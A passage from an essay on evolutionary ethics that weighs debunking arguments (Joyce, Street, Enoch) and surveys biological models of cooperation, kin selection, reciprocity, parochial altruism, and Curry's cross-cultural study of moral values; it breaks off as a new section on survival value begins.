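Singer still found Wilson's explanations valuable because they can make people less confident in a moral intuition. Nearly everyone believes that people should help their own families before strangers. Kin selection would explain this agreement just as well as a self-evident moral truth would. Such an explanation can therefore weaken an intuition's authority, which is the opposite of what advocates of evolutionary ethics usually want. Singer compared science to a fulcrum, which cannot move anything itself but gives people committed to reasoning a place to rest their lever.

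In Singer's example, he has 500 dollars and could spend it on a family holiday or give it to a scheme providing irrigation and medical care to poor people in Valod, India. Someone tells him that selection has inclined him to favour his own family. He does not conclude that he must take the holiday, because "I, and not my genes, am making the decision". Wilson might say that this "I" is a brain with an evolutionary history. Singer accepts that a complete causal account of behaviour may be possible, but points out that even an accurate prediction of his choice would leave him with a choice to make, because if someone told him the prediction, he could do the opposite.

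Singer saw that this kind of argument might discredit too much. Concern for strangers has causes too, and if every moral belief were equally suspect, people might as well keep the ones they had. His answer was that reason, which he compared to an escalator, can take people beyond what evolution prepared them for. The people who first counted by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that the same logic would lead to square roots and irrational numbers. Similarly, people who begin by justifying their conduct to their neighbours may find that they cannot say why a stranger's pain should count for less.

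The comparison explains well how moral concern can spread, but it does not show that all preference for one's family is irrational. Children do better when particular adults take special care of them, and an impartial person could approve of parental favouritism for that reason. Parents who know where the preference came from have a reason to re-examine it, and some of it will still seem justified. It is harder to find an impartial reason for buying a child a tenth pair of shoes while other children have no clean water. In 1981 Singer held that people choose their ultimate moral principles, though perhaps rationally. By the 2011 edition he had become more open to the idea of objective moral truths.

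### Wilson's position in *Consilience*

Wilson returned to the subject in *Consilience* (1998), which argued for uniting the sciences and the humanities, and in an essay from the same year, *The Biological Basis of Morality*. He presented the debate as a choice between transcendentalists, who think moral principles exist independently of human experience, and empiricists, who think human beings invented them. He counted himself an empiricist. *EO Wilson on the Foundations of Ethics*, in Philosophy Now, objects that he admits there are secular transcendentalists but argues only against a Christian one, who treats religious doctrine as self-evident. The omission matters because a secular philosopher who thinks reason can discover moral principles does not need that doctrine.

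Wilson pointed out that people had used belief in a higher moral law to defend slavery and conquest, but his own account is open to the same use. In the empiricist view, he wrote, ethics is conduct that a society favours consistently enough to express as a code. Slave-owning societies had such codes. If the definition only describes what people call ethics, it helps explain moral beliefs. If it is also a standard for how people should act, then an abolitionist in a slave-owning society ought to obey the slave code.

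Wilson had also become more modest about the state of the science. In 1975 he had wanted biologists to explain ethics "at all depths", but at the end of the 1998 essay he said that ethics and religion were "still too complex for present-day science to explain in depth" (reproduced in The Dish's *The Genetics Of Morality*, 2008).

A reviewer in Books and Culture read Wilson more sympathetically, as compatible with Christian theology and part of the natural-law tradition, which looks for moral guidance in what people need to live well. This reading gives Wilson a better argument than the one about the gene pool, because people have a reason to care about their own deepest needs. But the argument works best when those needs don't conflict, and Wilson had insisted that they often do. The man whose town is under attack needs his life, his children and his neighbours, and he can't work out which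 to give up from knowing how he came to need them.

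## Evolution as a reason to doubt moral claims

Singer thought that learning where a moral intuition came from could make people less confident in it. Other writers apply the same idea to every moral belief. Like Spencer, they trace morality to evolution, but they conclude that this origin is a reason to doubt moral beliefs.

### Darwin's bees and Cobbe's compass

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people living under the same conditions as hive-bees. He had little doubt that unmarried women would then consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill the drones, and that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought a bee with a human mind would also have a conscience. If she spared a brother, she would later feel that she ought to have killed him.

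Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer on religion and ethics who was then a friend of Darwin's, objected to this passage in her essay *Darwinism in Morals* (1871). She accepted evolution and thought it compatible with belief in God. She also accepted that duties change with circumstances, so that nobody would have a duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food. But she thought the principles behind our duties, such as benevolence, were as fixed as the axioms of geometry, and Darwin's bees seemed to her to follow a different principle. Until then, she wrote, people had believed that conscience points to one true pole, however unsteadily. If Darwin was right, it might point anywhere and be equally trustworthy in every direction, so right and wrong would exist only in our minds.

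Emma Darwin gave her husband's answer in a letter to F. P. Cobbe, explaining that intelligent bees would still act for the good of their community. On this view, the bees share our principle but apply it differently. Cobbe did not believe that it was always right to do what benefits the community, so she could reply that the bees were committing murder for a good cause. When Henry Sidgwick suggested that a superior bee would look for a milder solution, Charles Darwin doubted it, because he believed that many peoples had limited their numbers by killing infant girls.

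Cobbe also told Darwin that his theory would "sound the knell of the virtue of mankind" if people generally accepted it. In *Agnostic morality* in 1883, she said that ten years' observation had made her surer of this. A theory can be true and still do harm, so her prediction was no evidence against Darwin. Her comparison with a compass was a better argument. She was certain that conscience had authority, and inferred that it could not be merely a product of natural history. Someone equally certain of Darwin's account could accept her comparison and infer that conscience has no authority.

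### Duty as a useful illusion

Michael Ruse and Edward O. Wilson drew that conclusion in the 1980s. In *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, Ruse (2009) quotes their 1985 statement that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection" to make people cooperate well. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) denied that there are "extrasomatic" moral truths, which would exist outside our bodies. They traced moral premises to an "idiosyncratic genetic history", which humans share closely enough to agree on working codes of conduct.

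They thought the illusion is useful because it makes duty seem objective. People who feel bound by their promises make better partners than people who regard keeping a promise as a matter of taste, who would stop when it became inconvenient. Philosophy Now's *Necessary Illusions* compares us to people born wearing morally tinted spectacles and adds that we cannot shake off the illusion. If that is right, accepting the theory should do much less harm than Cobbe feared.

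If the theory is right, the man who could safely keep his neighbour's money has no real duty to repay it, however uneasy he feels. No one has a real duty to pursue Wilson's own values either, including the survival of the human gene pool.

Ruse and Wilson claim more than their evidence supports. Suppose that selection made people believe in objective duty because the belief helped them cooperate. They would then hold the belief whether or not it was true, but that would not show that it was false. Someone who answers a true-or-false quiz by tossing a coin still gets about half the answers right.

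### Joyce's belief pill

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce drew the more cautious conclusion that moral beliefs are unjustified. He compared them to beliefs caused by a pill. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024), which considers what such arguments imply for AI, gives a version of the example. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You now have no good reason to hold the belief until you look it up. The discovery does not show that the belief is false, and one species does grow wild in the north-west of the country.

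Joyce's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People form moral beliefs through an innate capacity, which evolved because it helped their ancestors cooperate.
2. The capacity would have helped them just as much if no moral belief had been true.
3. We can therefore explain why people have moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true.
4. If we can explain a belief in this way and have no independent evidence for it, the belief is unjustified.
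5. We have no independent evidence for moral beliefs.
6. Moral beliefs are therefore unjustified.

The first step is a claim about human history and may be wrong, or at least incomplete. An innate capacity to learn moral rules would not by itself explain why people came to condemn the slavery their grandparents had accepted. Joyce could answer that they extended sympathies that had evolved for other reasons, but he would then have to show that reasoning contributed nothing that could justify their new belief.

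The comparison with the pill is most doubtful at the fifth step. Someone who distrusts a belief about baobabs can ask a botanist, but someone who distrusts all her moral beliefs at once has nobody comparable to ask, because any argument that cruelty is wrong will rely on some other moral belief. Joyce can take this as a further reason for doubt. But we know that the pill is unreliable only because we still trust plenty of other beliefs about trees and drugs. Dale and Saad point out that when an argument casts doubt on a very large part of what we believe, rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than giving up the beliefs. Most people are surer that it is wrong to torture a child for fun than they are of any theory about their remote ancestors. Their confidence does not show which of Joyce's premises is false, however, and someone who has taken the pill may also feel very sure about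 baobabs.

### Street's dilemma for realists

Sharon Street aims her argument at realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of all our attitudes, including the attitudes we would have after reflection. In outline, Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be good or right.
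2. A realist must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value or that it had some relation to them.
3. If it had none, most of our judgements are probably mistaken, which is hard to believe.
4. If it had some, the realist has to say that selection favoured our ancestors for grasping those truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists therefore cannot give a satisfactory account of the relation, and we should reject realism.

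In support of the first premise, Street lists judgements that people in many cultures share: that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should treat people well in return for good treatment. Creatures that saw a favour as a reason to injure whoever did it would have left few descendants. In her account, selection worked on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and our considered judgements developed from such tendencies rather than being inherited in finished form. If we had evolved like lions, she suggests, men might often feel called upon to kill infants that were not their own, and the infants' mothers might soon welcome the killers' advances.

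Street compares a realist who denies any relation between selection and moral truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat would get there only by luck. One reply is that human beings can also reason, as a sailor can use a compass. Street answers that we can assess one moral judgement only by means of others, so if selection has distorted nearly all of them, we are using distorted judgements to correct distorted judgements. People have changed their views a great deal by reasoning, but if Street is right, this shows only that their beliefs became more consistent.

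The realist's other option is to say that true moral beliefs helped our ancestors survive. True beliefs about fires and predators did, because a fire can burn someone who fails to notice it. It is harder to see how an independent truth about value could hurt anyone who missed it. Street thinks the judgement "I should help those who help me" was useful in much the same way as the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface, because it made people respond in ways that left them with more descendants, whether or not it was true. The same explanation covers beliefs that many people now reject, such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment. A realist who says selection favoured true moral beliefs needs some other explanation for that belief.

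Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the realist on this point, arguing that the three main objections to a tracking account fail. The account is most plausible if moral facts are ordinary natural facts, such as facts about which practices let people live together peacefully, since anyone who noticed those facts would have benefited. But Street objects that such views only postpone the problem. We would still have to know that goodness consists in peaceful cooperation and not, say, in the dominance of one's own group, and selection has influenced our opinion about that too.

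Street avoids Joyce's conclusion that our moral beliefs are unjustified by denying that what is valuable is independent of our attitudes. If it depends on them, we can explain how creatures with evolved attitudes know what is valuable. Cobbe would have found the implications of this view unacceptable. If men had evolved like lions and, even after full reflection, still approved of killing other men's infants, Street's view would allow us to condemn them by our own values, but not to say they were mistaken about what they had reason to do.

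### Does the argument spread to other beliefs?

The philosopher Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that arguments of this kind are hard to limit to their intended targets, because someone who uses evolution to discredit one moral belief usually relies on others with a similar history. The problem may extend beyond morality. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a Harvard seminar handout from 2011, describes a common response to Street that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Selection also influenced how we weigh evidence. If no independent facts settle what evidence supports, a realist may ask in what sense the evidence supports Street's premise about evolution.

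Street and Joyce can answer that truth helps explain why some beliefs were useful. Suppose three lions go into a cave and two come out. If a man concludes that the cave is empty and walks in, the third lion will eat him. We cannot explain why counting correctly helps people survive without mentioning that lion, so selection gives us some reason to trust our eyesight and simple arithmetic.

This answer protects ordinary factual beliefs well, but it gives less protection to beliefs about what we ought to believe. The man would have been just as safe if he had expected a third lion without also thinking he had a reason to. Street could accept that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too, though many philosophers find that incredible. Joyce has more difficulty, because the fourth step of his argument is itself a claim about which beliefs are justified. If evolution discredits that claim,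 he can no longer use it against morality.

### Does it undermine only some moral beliefs?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argue that evolution discredits egoism but not universal benevolence. Selection can easily explain why people think their own interests matter most. The belief that a distant stranger's good matters as much as one's own is harder to explain this way, since people who acted on it would tend to leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore attribute that belief to reason. Singer had made a similar argument in 1981 about spending money on his own family.

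In 2014 Kahane pointed out that to promote everyone's good, as benevolence requires, we need to know what is good for people. The obvious answers are that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but selection explains these beliefs at least as well as it explains egoism. If that explanation discredits them, a benevolent person will know that everyone counts equally but not what to do for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that we know pain is bad by feeling it. That is plausible for one's own pain, but it does not yet give anyone an independent reason to relieve a stranger's.

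A belief also gains no support from the fact that selection cannot explain it. Street observes, for example, that people never judge an object's being purple to be a reason to scream at it. If somebody did come to believe this, the lack of an evolutionary explanation would not make the belief more likely to be true. The case for benevolence has to rest on the argument that one person's suffering matters as much as another's. Evolution can at most weaken the opposing belief that one's own suffering matters more.

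### Enoch on the goodness of survival

Street says that a realist who sees any relation between selection and moral truth must claim that selection favoured people for grasping the truth. David Enoch (2010) suggested a different relation. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Enoch thinks a third fact, that survival is at least somewhat good, may similarly connect our moral beliefs with moral truths. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, such as the belief that they should feed their children. If survival is good, conduct that promotes it will often be good too, so many of these beliefs will be roughly true even though selection did not favour them for being true.

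Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, similarly argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if pleasure is usually good and the other side if it is not, so the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already faced about moral knowledge. But people can't tell whether their moral beliefs are reliable without knowing whether pleasure is usually good.

Enoch's assumption that survival is good is open to the same doubt. The judgement that we have reason to promote our own survival comes first on Street's list, and selection would have led us to make it whether or not it was true. Enoch can reply that nobody can defend any way of forming beliefs without relying on it somewhere, just as we have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. That is a fair point, but an eye test can reveal bad eyesight, whereas the moral beliefs of nearly any evolved creature could pass Enoch's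 test. Darwin's bees could assume that the survival of the hive is good, observe that selection had led them to promote it, and conclude that they were right to kill their brothers. Enoch has shown how evolved creatures could have moral knowledge if survival is good, but he hasn't given anyone who doubts that survival is good a reason to believe it.

Someone who assumes that survival is good cannot then claim to have learned this from evolution. Suppose a shopkeeper sets a spring scale by assuming that a certain stone weighs one kilogram. He can then use the scale to weigh flour. But if he puts the stone back on the scale and reads one kilogram, he has learned nothing about its weight, because he would have got that reading whatever it weighed. Similarly, someone who assumes that survival is good can infer that many evolved moral beliefs are roughly true. But he cannot cite our evolved belief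 that survival is good as evidence for his assumption, because he trusted evolved beliefs only by making it.

Enoch avoids this circle because he is only defending realism against the charge that it makes moral knowledge impossible. An advocate of evolutionary ethics who borrowed his reply would risk arguing in a circle. Wilson, for example, could not use it to show that we ought to value the survival of the gene pool. He would first need a reason to value survival that did not come from evolution, and he would then no longer need evolution to show that survival is good.

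## Does natural selection favour what we call good?

Spencer expected evolution to make people kinder, while Thomas Huxley thought societies improve by restraining the habits that had helped people's ancestors win the struggle for existence. Each relied on a claim about the kind of conduct natural selection favours. Biologists have since worked out when a tendency to help others will spread and when it will die out. Their work helps show how far Huxley was right that immoral feelings evolved as well as moral ones.

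### Kropotkin's answer to the gladiators' show

In *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888), five years before his Romanes Lecture, Thomas Huxley compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. The animals are fairly well treated and set to fight, and the strongest, quickest and most cunning survive to fight again. He thought early human life was much the same, a "continual free fight" outside the temporary ties of the family.

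Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, replied in essays that he began publishing in 1890 and collected in *Mutual Aid* (1902). As a young man he had travelled in eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria, where he saw animals struggling mainly against the weather. Frosts and snowstorms returned every year in late May, when the trees were in blossom and insects were swarming. Even in the few places where animals were plentiful, he did not find a bitter struggle between members of the same species, although he was "eagerly looking for it".

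Kropotkin filled his first chapter with animals that help one another. One of his examples was the burying beetle, which lays its eggs in the ground beside a dead mouse or bird. When a beetle finds a corpse too big to bury alone, several others join it, and he believed that they did not quarrel over who would lay her eggs there. He concluded that sociable species generally do best, but he did not deny that animals also compete. *Mutual aid an introduction and evaluation* quotes him calling mutual aid "as much a law of nature as mutual struggle". The political theorist Ruth Kinna notes that he quoted Huxley's essay selectively when he accused Huxley of reducing Darwin's idea of struggle "to its narrowest limits".

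Kropotkin's examples are good evidence that animals do not survive mainly by fighting their own kind. But selection does not require fighting, as Huxley's garden illustrates. Even in a peaceful herd, some members leave more young than others. Kropotkin therefore needed to explain why a beetle that let the others dig, and then laid her eggs beside the mouse, would not leave more young than the diggers. The benefit to the species does not explain this, since the idle beetle's young benefit too.

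Burying beetles are also less gentle than he thought. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention that the beetles kill some of their own larvae and feed them to the rest. When a dead mouse is too small to feed the whole brood, parents that do this may raise more healthy young than parents that let every larva go hungry. Natural selection can therefore favour parents that kill some of their offspring as well as care for them.

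### Helping relatives

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton published a condition for the evolution of help between relatives. Help spreads if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the recipient carries a particular gene of the helper's because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. It is a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins.

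Suppose a bird gives food to her sister and, as a result, raises one chick fewer while her sister raises three more. If a rare gene makes her do this, the lost chick had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. Her sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene and would pass it to half her chicks, so each of the three extra chicks has a one-in-four chance. On average the gene loses half a copy and gains three-quarters, so it spreads. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer, because the sisters' relatedness, a half, times the three chicks gained is greater than the one lost. If the birds were half-sisters, the product would be only three-quarters and the gene would die out. A cousin would have to gain more than eight chicks for the gene to spread.

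This explains why parents in so many species work hard for their young. But selection can work against help that does more good than harm. If the sister gained only one and a half chicks, there would be more chicks altogether, but the gene for helping would decline. A bird that counted every chick equally would still help her sister, and would leave fewer copies of her genes than a bird that refused.

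### Helping those who help in return

Unrelated animals can also do well by exchanging help. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to help the other. Suppose each scores 3 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper scores 0 and the other scores 5. Refusing is better for each player whatever the other does, so in a single round selection favours refusal, even though both players would do better if both helped.

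Repeating the game can change this. A player using the strategy called tit-for-tat helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did last. Over ten rounds, the possible pairs score as follows:

| Pair of players | Tit-for-tat scores | Constant refuser scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat players | 30 each | – |
| Tit-for-tat and a refuser | 9 | 14 |
| Two refusers | – | 10 each |

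In a population of tit-for-tat players, a player who always refuses to cooperate scores 14 while everyone else scores about 30, so refusal cannot spread. A single tit-for-tat player among refusers scores 9 while they score 10, so cooperation has difficulty getting started. But tit-for-tat does better than refusal if more than one partner in seventeen plays it.

The cooperation depends on the players expecting to meet again. A player who knows that the tenth round is the last can refuse to cooperate in it and score 5 instead of 3, because the other player has no chance to retaliate. A man who owes money to a neighbour about to emigrate is in the same position, so reciprocity does not favour repaying the loan. Nor does it favour helping a dying stranger, who cannot return the help.

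Tit-for-tat also returns injuries. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakenly refuses to cooperate, they take turns punishing each other, and their average score falls from 3 to 2.5 until another mistake interrupts the pattern. People have often treated such retaliation as a duty. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and 90 of 168 societies accepted vengeance by a whole kin group.

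In larger groups, people can also band together to punish someone who exploits the rest. In a comment on that article, the economist Herbert Gintis suggests that hunting weapons made punishment much easier. Once any man could kill a stronger man in his sleep, leaders had to persuade people instead of bullying them. This may well have helped to produce norms of fairness, but a group can use the same threat to enforce cruel customs or silence a critic.

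### How altruists can lose in every group and still gain

Darwin had relied on competition between tribes to explain bravery and loyalty. Altruists can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population. In a simple example, two groups have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Without altruism, each member would have one child on average. Each altruist gives up 0.2 of a child to produce a benefit worth one child, which all 100 members of the group share equally, including those who contribute nothing.

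| | Children per altruist | Children per selfish member | Altruists before | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.6 | 1.8 | 80 of 100 | 128 of 164 (78%) |
| Second group | 1.0 | 1.2 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 116 (17%) |
| Both groups | 1.48 | 1.32 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 148 of 280 (53%) |

Selfish members do better in both groups, so the altruists' share of each group falls. But the group with more altruists grows much faster, so the altruists' share of the whole population rises.

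The altruists gain because most of them live with other altruists. On average, 68 per cent of an altruist's group are altruists, compared with 32 per cent of a selfish person's group. That difference of 0.36 outweighs the 0.2 that each altruist gives up. If the children then mixed evenly, altruists would make up 53 per cent of both groups, lose this advantage and fall to about 49 per cent in the next generation. If the groups never mixed, selfishness would eventually take over in each. The process can continue only if something keeps the groups different, such as new groups forming unevenly or successful groups replacing others.

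A gene for helping spreads through kin selection when the help goes mainly to others who carry the gene, as relatives often do, or through reciprocity when it goes mainly to those who will help in return. Both processes therefore tend to favour helping some individuals and not others. A disposition to help anyone in need, including people who take advantage of it, is much less likely to spread.

### Generosity and war in Choi and Bowles's simulation

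In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed that warfare could have kept human groups different enough for altruism to evolve. In their computer simulation, each person inherits two traits, which make them altruistic or not and parochial or tolerant. Altruists help their own group at a loss to themselves. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, while tolerant people can trade with them peacefully. Only parochial altruists fight, because nobody else is both hostile to outsiders and willing to risk death for the group.

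*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) describes the steps of the same researchers' program. The program starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all tolerant and selfish. In every generation each group meets another. The more parochial people there are, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile; if half of each group is tolerant, the chance of hostility is 75 per cent. Tolerant people benefit from a peaceful meeting. A hostile meeting may lead to war, with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups tend to avoid fighting.

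Suppose parochial altruists make up 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. A hostile meeting leads to war three times in ten. The group with more fighters has a 65 per cent chance of winning; otherwise the groups draw. On average, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, each survivor in the losing group then has a 75 per cent chance of dying, and the winners' children replace the dead. Everyone then takes part in the exchange within their own group, has children in proportion to their success and dies. A quarter of the new generation moves between groups, and occasional mutations change a trait. The program repeats these steps for 50,000 generations.

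The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, most people were tolerant and selfish, about 4 per cent were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike one, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. A commentary quoted by Bownds (2007) describes the two conditions as "selfish traders" and "generous warriors". People who were both generous and tolerant, as most moralists would recommend, remained rare in both.

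Neither altruism nor parochialism did well alone, because altruists bore costs for their groups and parochial people missed the benefits of trade. Where both traits were common, groups with many fighters often destroyed groups with few, and the fighters' bravery mainly benefited other fighters. Even so, a parochial altruist would usually have left more children by changing type, so the behaviour was a real sacrifice.

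The result did not require constant war. In the warlike condition, war killed 3.6 per cent of the population each generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles took from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Larger groups or more migration made parochial altruists less common by reducing the differences between groups. Estimates of prehistoric warfare are disputed, and the explanation would be weaker if wars were rarer or less deadly.

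Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they did not find genes for altruism or hostility. They showed only that such traits could have evolved together. They also stress that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. However, they cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea that fits their account. People gave more to members of their own language group, and when the victim belonged to their group, they punished ungenerous outsiders more severely than ungenerous members of the group.

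In this simulation, the hostility to outsiders that Darwin noticed in many tribes helps produce the loyalty and courage that he valued. Anyone who argues that courage has moral authority because it helped groups survive would have to accept a similar argument for hostility to outsiders. Kropotkin could still say that cooperation is a major factor in evolution, but people also cooperate to fight wars.

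### Seven kinds of cooperation

In his theory of morality as cooperation, Oliver Scott Curry argues that human morality is a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Some of these solutions evolved biologically, and people invented others. Because there are several such problems, he predicts several kinds of moral value and lists seven: helping one's family, helping one's group, reciprocity, bravery, respect for superiors, fairness in dividing resources, and respect for property.

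Bravery and deference belong on the list because rivals can avoid a harmful fight if one shows its strength and the weaker one gives way. Game theorists also expect people to divide a disputed resource in proportion to their bargaining power, so the shares are equal only if the people are equally powerful. Cooperation in this sense can include arrangements that many people would call unjust, such as a peasant handing over half his crop to avoid a beating.

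Curry and colleagues tested the prediction that people everywhere approve of these kinds of conduct. They chose 60 societies from six regions in an archive of reports by anthropologists. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material. They searched under headings such as ethics and norms and collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 such judgements in 761 paragraphs, and all but one of the judgements were favourable.

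| Behaviour | Societies in which coders found approval | Paragraphs showing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 47 (78%) | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 (73%) | 127 |
| Reciprocity | 43 (72%) | 151 |
| Bravery | 32 (53%) | 101 |
| Respect for superiors | 35 (58%) | 133 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 (15%) | 17 |
| Respecting property | 54 (90%) | 218 |

The only unfavourable judgement came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs describe the same people condemning theft.

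The results make it hard to believe that moral codes vary without limit. If many societies despised loyalty to kin or thought it wrong to return favours, a search this large should have found some of them. The gaps in the table are weaker evidence, because coders found more of the values in societies that anthropologists had written more about. A society with no recorded norm of fairness may have had one that no anthropologist wrote about.

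The method also made approval easy to find. Under the coding instructions, the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Two of the researchers read all the paragraphs first, and an independent coder who did not know the hypothesis checked only the 1,426 they had marked as relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was 0.58 overall but only 0.14 for dividing resources, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers explained that the independent coder had counted sharing in general, and all three then discussed their differences until they agreed. Closer checking would probably change some of the counts but would be unlikely to turn much approval into condemnation, since the coders never disagreed about which of the two a paragraph showed.

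### The machine reading of 256 societies

Because reading so many paragraphs by hand is slow, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the survey to 196 more societies, making 256 in all. With five colleagues, they listed words and phrases for keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, starting with 371 items for the virtues and 148 for the vices. They added related words from a large database of English and removed bad matches by hand, such as the many words for the penis that "member" had produced. A program then counted how often the listed words appeared in the anthropologists' accounts.

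They again found most of the seven values in most societies, in every region. The results varied slightly by region and by how people made a living. The new counts matched the earlier hand-coding well enough that the researchers considered the method validated.

The larger sample is valuable because a sample of 60 might have missed the exceptions. But the study used the same archive and shared an author with the first, so it is not an independent test. A word count is also a cruder measure of approval than a careful reading. The word "loyal" may show that an anthropologist was writing about loyalty, but not who owed it to whom or what happened to people who refused. The bravery category had also changed to include generosity.

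### Is all morality about cooperation?

The survey shows that people approve of seven kinds of cooperation, but not that morality consists of nothing else. In a comment on the 2019 article, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also care about sex and the treatment of the dead. People outraged by a man who has sex with a pig, he wrote, are hardly complaining that he is a bad cooperator. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021) also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) looks for categories in ancient lists of acts that were thought to bring divine punishment, and questions whether existing theories cover the moral concerns of non-Western societies.

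Curry and colleagues replied that much of sexual morality may concern cooperation between partners, parents and rivals. That is plausible for adultery, which breaks an agreement, but less so for masturbation, which they suggest people may despise as a sign that a man cannot attract a mate. Smith and Kurzban mentioned the Indian ban on killing cows, and Curry's group answered that people might regard cows as members of the family. It is hard to say what would refute a theory that allows explanations this flexible. The theory also holds that people condemn one kind of cooperation only when it conflicts with a more valuable kind, so the Chuuk's admiration for a bold thief did not count against it. For such cases to test the theory, the researchers would have to say in advance which kind of cooperation should take priority.

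Smith and Kurzban also argued that moral rules often prevent people from benefiting one another. They gave the example of laws against selling kidneys, which may lead to the deaths of patients who cannot get a transplant. In an experiment they cite, one player did three times as much work as another before the two players divided the earnings. The one who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, and the other thought equal shares fairer. Curry and colleagues accept that people prefer the kind of cooperation that suits them best, as their theory predicts. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an explanation, but it means evolved feelings about fairness will not settle what is fair.

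The survey did not measure how people rank the seven values, although most serious disagreements are about ranking. In another comment, the philosopher David Wong recalled that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both thinkers valued family and justice, so knowing that every society does too would not have helped the son decide.

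More recent research has mostly used the theory's categories without repeating the survey. *Separate and unequal* (2026), for example, uses them to study how people judge others in different areas of morality. *Questioning origins* (2025) argues that accounts of how morality evolved often contain ethical assumptions of their own. That warning applies here, because researchers who define morality as whatever promotes cooperation cannot then claim to have discovered that cooperation is moral.

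### People outside the group

The seven values include little about how to treat strangers. In the 2019 survey, helping one's group included favouring its members and going to war to defend it. Coders could count a rule against theft even if it protected only group members. Respect for property appeared in more societies than any other value, but Curry and colleagues noted that societies varied greatly in who could own what, including "each other". A society that punished people for helping slaves escape might therefore have counted as respecting property. The theory also predicts that people will regard some of the harm done in conflicts between groups as morally neutral.

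Loyalty within a group can make it harder to cooperate with outsiders. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) compared unusually altruistic people with the general public and tested whether the altruists cared more about fairness and less about loyalty to family and group. The results only partly supported its hypotheses, and many people who help strangers are also devoted to their families, so it would be too simple to treat loyalty as the opposite of wider concern.

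Trade may be one way concern spreads. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that stories about trust, helpfulness and moral rules that apply to everyone were more prominent in societies with money and trade between communities. He found tentative evidence that trade was part of the cause. The stories people tell may not match how they behave, since a merchant may tell his children to be honest with everyone while cheating foreigners. But the finding suggests that Choi and Bowles's choice between selfish traders and generous warriors is too narrow. Traders can also be taught to value generosity, without any change in their genes.

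The evidence therefore supports Kropotkin's claim that selection can favour cooperation, but not Spencer's expectation that it will lead to sympathy for everyone. Spencer would have a better case if researchers found that sacrifices for strangers regularly spread even when the helpers gained nothing through kinship, returned help or a good reputation. Strong evidence that war was rare among early human groups would mean that their generosity probably did not evolve through war, but it would not show that selection leads to sympathy for everyone. Researchers could also reread the anthropologists' reports and record whether each rule protected outsiders. If most societies turned out to condemn robbing a foreigner as severely as robbing a neighbour, human morality would be much less parochial than the present evidence suggests.

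## Can survival value show that we ought to do something?

Suppose that two fishermen share a boat and divide every catch equally. Men who divided fairly have generally found it easier to keep a partner, so their families ate better and more of their children grew up. An advocate of evolutionary ethics might argue:

1. Dividing the catch fairly promoted the survival of the people who did it.
2. Therefore we ought to divide the catch fairly.

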